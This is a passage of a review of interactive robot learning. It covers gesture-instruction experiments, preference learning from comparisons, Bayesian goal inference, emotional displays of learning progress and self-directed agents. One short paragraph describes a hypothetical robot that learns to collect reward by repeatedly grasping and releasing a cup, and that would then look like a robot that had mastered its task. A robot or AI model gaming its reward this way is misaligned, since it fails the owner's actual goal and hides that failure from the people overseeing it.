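In the small version of the task, the robot registered only whether an object was plain or patterned, which gave 72 states. In the large version it also registered color and size, which gave 864. Each version had four sessions with instructions and four without, for a total of 16. A session ended when the teacher had presented six objects two or three times each, whether or not the robot had learned the task.

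Instructions reduced the average training time from 33 to 25 minutes in the small version and from 67 to 31 in the large one. The difference in how quickly the robot learned was larger. In the small version, it needed at most 17 minutes to learn the task with instructions and at most 36 without. In the large version, it needed at most 24 minutes with instructions, but without them it had not fully learned the task after an hour. Instructions also reduced the average number of steps the robot spent in undesired states, such as holding an object in the wrong hand, from 70 to 10 in the large version.

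These are big differences, but the only teacher was Najar, the paper's first author. Someone who designed the system knows which gestures the camera recognizes easily, when to give them, and that each should have only one meaning. A screen on the robot's head also showed the current state, the instruction the robot had recorded for that state, the last action and the reward it had registered. A teacher without this screen would have to guess whether the robot had registered a gesture, and would probably repeat many gestures.

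The robot also used a different algorithm from the one in the simulations. It used Q-learning instead of an actor-critic design, and it learned the gestures by an older method, which treats each gesture as a state in a second learning problem. When the teacher gives feedback at every step, as Najar did, the older method works as well as copying the task model's updates. But unlike copying, it needs an instruction at every step to learn properly from a reward function. In the simulations with a reward function alone, the older method took 2,881 steps to learn sorting, compared with 1,248 for copying. The copying rule, which makes TICS suitable for a teacher who gestures only occasionally, has therefore been tested in simulation but not in the robot test.

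The choice of task also helped. An object's color and size don't affect where it belongs, so the large version adds hundreds of states that have the same correct actions as other states, which is when unlabeled instructions help most. A program that learned to ignore color might get part of the same benefit without gestures, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

### Other teachers and newer robots

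No one appears to have since tested TICS with lay teachers, and the closest evidence comes from related systems. *IFTT-PIN* (McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues, 2024) applies Grizou's consistency principle to entering a PIN. The user privately decides which of nine blank buttons mean yellow and which mean gray. The screen then colors each digit yellow or gray, and the user presses a button that means the color of the digit they want to enter. As the colors change, the program rules out any digit that would require a button to have meant both colors.

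The 24 participants could do this. After three weeks, they made errors in about 4% of entries, no worse than on an ordinary keypad. But they took 38 seconds to enter a four-digit PIN, compared with 24 on a similar interface with two buttons of fixed color, and they rated the fixed version much higher for usability (80 against 58, where 68 is average). Many started with all nine buttons, and most ended up using two or three. People may want less freedom to invent signals than proponents of unlabeled instructions assume, although this task was unusual in offering nine buttons for only two meanings.

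*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) did without both the feedback and the list of tasks. Its program starts with a random link between a person's commands and the resulting actions, then looks for the link that makes the commands most informative about what happens next. The method assumes that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. After less than 30 minutes of training, twelve people using a deliberately distorted mouse reached their targets faster than with a random link. Only one person, again the first author, tested the method with hand gestures.

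Language models have since made it largely unnecessary for a robot to learn by trial and error what verbal instructions such as "pick it up with your right hand" mean. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), twelve participants typed corrections to a simulated robot in their own words, for instance to keep it from carrying coffee over electronics. The experimenters had chosen the preferences the participants were to convey, and the robot learned them from the corrections together with demonstrations by experts.

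Gestures have not benefited as much. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GIVE*, observe that current vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, treat handling objects as a purely text-driven task. They draw the user's hand skeleton and a ray from the fingertip onto the robot's camera image, and add a written description of the gesture. This helps when "give me that one" comes with a pointing finger, because most people understand pointing the same way. Most people would not know that a closed fist means "use your right hand", so the robot would still need either an explanation or something like TICS. Private signals are probably most useful to people who cannot speak clearly or make the usual gestures.

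Even a shared gesture is useful only if the robot perceives it correctly. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), twelve adults used speech and pointing to help a robot find hidden objects, and 96% of the 75 trials succeeded. The error rate for pointing gestures was 13.6%. Only about 15% of the robot's inappropriate responses were due to its learned policy, and most of the rest were due to perception or the participants.

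## Inferring what the teacher prefers and intends

When a teacher says "good" as the robot sets a cup on the shelf, the robot can interpret this feedback in three ways. It can infer that the teacher approves of this action in this state, which is how the shaping methods and TICS use feedback. It can infer that the teacher prefers cups on the shelf to cups on the table, however they get there. Or it can infer that the teacher has a particular goal, such as clearing the table for dinner.

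If someone moves the shelf, the movements the teacher approved no longer work, but the teacher's preference still holds. If the teacher's goal was to clear the table, the robot should take the plates as well.

### Preferences from comparisons

The best-known way to learn preferences is to ask people which of two behaviors is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs this way, without access to the tasks' reward functions. A person watches two clips of the program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. A neural network then estimates a reward for every step, on the assumption that the chance of preferring clip A to clip B is

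exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the total reward over the clip. If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the person should choose A 73% of the time. The network adjusts its rewards to make the answers people actually gave more probable, while the program learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much of the estimated reward as it can.

The percentage depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The answers therefore show that one clip is better than another, but not whether either is good.

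Comparing whole clips helps with the loops that praise can create. Suppose the person sees the robot step forward and back in one clip and stand still in the other, and rates them equally good. If standing still has a reward of 0 and the step forward has a reward of 1, the step back must have a reward of −1. The person has in effect criticized the step back without having to remember to. A loop too long to fit in a clip could still go unnoticed.

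Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior whose reward function is hard to write. People had to judge less than 1% of the program's interactions because the estimated reward function evaluated the rest.

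Najar and Chetouani's survey classifies such comparisons as evaluative feedback, but they differ considerably from the feedback one person gives while teaching a robot live. Someone comparing clips can take their time and judges everything in the clip, whereas a live teacher usually judges a single action and has to react before the next one begins.

The two methods may also learn different people's preferences. The live teacher is often the person who will use the robot. The contractors knew the task only from a description of one or two sentences. If 60% of such contractors prefer a fast robot and 40% a gentle one, the formula gives the fast clip a total about 0.4 higher. A program that maximizes reward will then be fast every time, even though 40% prefer a gentle robot.

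People help train language models by comparing two answers to the same prompt. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, including Chetouani, see parallels with robot teaching, since both involve learning from noisy human data. They add that the work on language models still lacks real-time interaction.

### Goals from movements

Learning a reward function takes hundreds of comparisons. A robot may be able to infer a goal from a single movement if it has a list of possible goals and a policy for each. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after a demonstration:

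P(goal | demonstration) ∝ P(goal) × π(a₁|s₁, goal) × π(a₂|s₂, goal) × …

For each goal, the robot multiplies together the probabilities of the teacher's actions under that goal and weights the product by how likely the goal was beforehand. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a teacher is equally likely to want either of two cups on a table. If their hand moves straight ahead, which is equally likely for both cups, the odds stay even. If it veers left, which happens with probability 0.8 when people want the left cup and 0.2 when they want the right one, the probability that the teacher wants the left cup rises to 0.8.

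A pragmatic learner also assumes that the teacher is trying to be understood. A helpful teacher who wanted the right cup would avoid veering left. The learner might therefore put the two probabilities at 0.05 and 0.95, and be 95% sure of the left cup after the same movement.

That confidence is justified only if the teacher is being helpful. If they are simply reaching for a cup, the correct figure is still 80%, so the learner will be wrong one time in five, rather than the one time in twenty its confidence implies. More evidence of the same kind makes it more overconfident. After two such movements, its confidence is 99.7% when it should be about 94%.

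### Teachers who demonstrate clearly

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani tested what clear demonstrations and better inference contribute to learning. All the teachers and learners were programs. The main environment simulated robot arms with three colored blocks and had 35 possible goals, including stacks and pyramids.

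In one situation, the red and green blocks start close together and the blue block is further away. A naive teacher, trained only to reach its goals, moves the blue block next to the red one whether the goal is "blue close to red" or "all three together". For the first goal, a pedagogical teacher instead moves the red block to the blue one, leaving the green block behind so that the goal is unambiguous.

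The pedagogical teacher learns to do this from an extra reward. Whenever it reaches a goal in training, it uses the Bayesian formula to infer a goal from its own movements, and gets a bonus if that is the goal it was pursuing. In a test on 500 ambiguous situations, the naive teacher's demonstrations of two different goals achieved the same result 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher.

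The learners infer the goal of each demonstration using their own policies, and the teacher then tells them whether they were right. If they were wrong, they discard the demonstration. The pragmatic learner, unlike the literal one, also gets the bonus for making its own goals recognizable from its movements.

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred (100 demonstrations per goal) | Goals reached (100 per goal) | Combined score (100 per goal) | Combined score (1,000 per goal) |
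|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The combined score is the product of the two accuracies. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the best pairing scored four times as high as the worst, and changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. With 1,000, the differences were much smaller, and the teacher mattered slightly more.

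This learner is "pragmatic" in an unusual sense, because it has no model of the teacher and so doesn't assume that the teacher is being helpful. The bonus makes its policies for different goals easier to tell apart, and the learner uses these policies to interpret demonstrations, which is probably why it did well even with a naive teacher. A learner that expected a helpful teacher could do badly with a naive one. If it saw the blue block move next to the red one, it would conclude that the goal was to bring all three together, because a helpful teacher who wanted only blue and red together would have moved the red block. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm a false belief about the teacher can do.

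The method assumes that the teacher moves as the learner would. This was reasonable for two simulated arms with the same possible actions, but a person's arm moves differently from a robot's. It also used far more teaching than a person would put up with. The 3,500 demonstrations, 100 for each of 35 goals, would take about 58 hours at one a minute. With ten per goal, the best pairing still ranked first, but no learner mastered all the goals.

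### Goals that people leave unsaid

A list of possible goals doesn't help if the person leaves out part of what they want. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), which Chetouani co-wrote, is about people who omit something because they think it is bound to happen. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and pass through the city center on the way, but doesn't know about the metro, which can bypass both.

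The method starts from a set of beliefs the person might have about the city. For each belief, the program finds the places that every route to the goal would pass through, which are the candidates for unstated goals. If the program can plan a route through all of them, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about one place at a time, choosing its questions to minimize the expected cost.

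Suppose no route can include both the river and the center, and the program estimates a 20% chance that the tourist cares about the river and a 70% chance that they care about the center. If it asks about the river first, it needs a second question only if the tourist says yes, so it asks 1.2 questions on average. If it asks about the center first, the average is 1.7. The program should therefore start with the place the tourist is less likely to care about.

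Tulli and colleagues assume that people can recognize an unstated goal when asked about it, even if they could not have listed it beforehand. This seems reasonable for a river crossing. They also assume that the program's set of possible beliefs includes the person's real one, which is harder to justify. The evaluation was in simulation, so it doesn't show whether people would answer reliably or how many questions they would tolerate.

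Still, asking people what they intend can resolve uncertainty that remains after prediction. In *When the Inference Meets the Explicitness*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2026) point out that systems that predict people's intentions remain uncertain because human behavior is partly random.

### Showing the teacher how learning is going

Teachers also make inferences about the robot. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) sorts people's ideas about a learning robot into four themes: its goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. When these ideas are wrong, people may teach in ways that hinder the robot's learning. A screen like the one used with TICS may help, but most people would not know how to use a display of states and rewards.

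In *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, Broekens and Chetouani (2021) propose that robots express their learning as emotion. They build on Broekens's theory that treats emotions as forms of the temporal-difference error, with joy as a positive error and distress as a negative one. The robot in the earlier example would have shown joy with an intensity of 0.4 when it brought the cup above the shelf, because its error was 0.4. As the robot's estimates improve, the errors shrink and the joy fades, much as people get used to a repeated pleasure.

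Hope and fear are errors that the robot anticipates. To produce them, it needs a model of what its actions lead to, which it uses to simulate the next few steps. If some simulations end with a large negative error, for example because the robot drops a cup, it shows fear before it moves.

Broekens and Chetouani's main example is a new household robot that explores the bedroom because it is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the house. The owner thinks it is lost and leads it back to the living room. If the robot looked happy in the bedroom and distressed when pulled away, the owner would probably leave it alone. They also want the robot to interpret human emotions in the same terms, with anger as a negative error and encouragement as a kind of hope supplied from outside.

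A weakness of the proposal, which follows from its own definition, is that a step can go better than the robot expected without bringing it any closer to what the owner wants. A robot that had just discovered it could earn bonuses by grasping and releasing a cup would look delighted. This could be a useful warning at first, but once the robot had learned the habit, its prediction errors would be close to zero and it would look the same as a robot that had mastered the task.

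Broekens and Chetouani leave several practical questions open, including whether joy is the right expression for learning that is going well and how long an expression should last. Their paper contains no experiment with users. *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023) reports a later experiment in which 61 adults taught a small humanoid robot the names of three colors. The teacher named a color, the robot changed the color of its eyes, and the teacher said whether it was right. One group's robot expressed no emotions, another's expressed them through poses and phrases, and the third's also named the color it was hopeful or afraid about.

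The emotions made no significant difference to how people taught or how fast the robot learned. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people found the emotional robot more novel than the plain one (3.7 against 3.2 on a five-point scale).

The idea had little chance to work in this task because anyone could see whether the eyes were the right color, and the teacher's main decision was which color to name next. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens recommend more complex tasks in which the robot has some autonomy and its emotions show people how they could influence it. Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *Grounding Insight* (2026), for example, proposes an artificial emotion signal for explaining reinforcement learning programs to people.

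### Robots with goals of their own

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021), with Chetouani as the last author, argues that teachable robots should routinely pursue goals that nobody has given them. An autotelic agent sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them.

Sigaud and colleagues base their argument on research on children, who can learn by direct instruction, by free play, or by guided play, in which an adult steers what the child is already exploring. They cite evidence that guided play works best. They compare interactive reinforcement learning to direct instruction because the teacher has to supply every new task and monitor the robot's progress, which is too much work if the robot is to keep learning for years. A robot that only explores avoids this burden, but it would be useless and perhaps dangerous if it ignored people's needs.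 Sigaud and colleagues therefore want robots that choose their own goals and let people influence the choice.

Their best evidence comes from a simulated robot that learns to arrange five blocks. A program acting as tutor suggests an arrangement at the edge of what the robot has discovered. If the robot succeeds, the tutor suggests another one block move beyond it. The robot can practice both later on its own. The experimenters varied how often the tutor chose the goal, from 0 to 100% of practice, and a moderate share worked best.

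The tutor had a copy of the robot's own map of the goals it had discovered, which no parent or robot owner has. A human tutor would have to guess where the edge of that map was, so guided play depends on the robot showing its progress in some way. The robot also took up every suggestion immediately. Sigaud and colleagues think that a more realistic agent would weigh the tutor's goals against its own, and that some agents would then be more teachable than others, as some children are. Weighing goals this way may suit a robot that is playing with blocks, but an owner who tells a robot to stop will want it to stop, whatever it was exploring.

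### Interactive teaching and large datasets

In a 2025 paper, Baraka and colleagues bring these concerns together as a research field they call human-interactive robot learning. The paper has 19 authors and grew out of three workshops. Chetouani is among those credited with leading sections or contributing significantly to the content.

They define the field by four minimal assumptions: at least one robot interacts with at least one person, the robot gets better at a task as a result, the person influences what the robot does, and the robot influences what the person tells it. The last assumption excludes a robot that learns alone from recorded demonstrations, because its actions can't change those demonstrations.

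Baraka and colleagues sort the open problems into four groups:

- **The human.** Researchers need to know how people naturally teach, how to keep them from getting tired or frustrated, and whom the robot should ask. In a household, the grandfather may be the best person to ask about cooking and the mother about the car.
- **Robot learning.** Robots have to cope with teachers who contradict themselves or each other, learn from few examples, and refuse dangerous instructions.
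- **Interaction.** The person and the robot need compatible ideas of what the other can do, and each has to adapt as the other changes.
- **The broader context.** If a robot learns something harmful, it is unclear whether the engineer or the teacher is responsible. The field also needs to work with other disciplines and with the people its robots will affect.

Baraka and colleagues also warn that enthusiasm for large collections of pre-recorded data is overshadowing interactive teaching. As they describe it, the opposing view is that the learning methods are already good enough and robots just need enough of the right data. They reply that language models train on trillions of examples, and that a robot recording 30 frames a second would need more than 1,000 years to collect that many. Data from real interactions is also messy, and a robot in someone's home may have neither the computing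 power for such models nor a reliable connection to a data center.

The 1,000-year figure assumes a single robot. Ten thousand robots recording continuously would collect a trillion frames in about six weeks, and Baraka and colleagues concede that larger numbers of robots may eventually close the gap. The practical case for large datasets is also strong. If a robot can already grasp a cup when it arrives, nobody has to spend an afternoon teaching it by saying "good" and "wrong".

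*Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tests household agents on 290 preferences, such as where objects belong and what order to do a task in. The strongest models made almost no errors in planning tasks that involve discrete choices when they were told the preference, but their performance dropped sharply when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations. Large-scale training had apparently given them most of the planning ability they needed, but not the ability to work out what a particular person wanted.

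Having the model put the inferred preference into words before acting recovered much of the loss. It would also let the person correct a wrong guess before the robot moves, the kind of exchange Baraka and colleagues want more robots to have.
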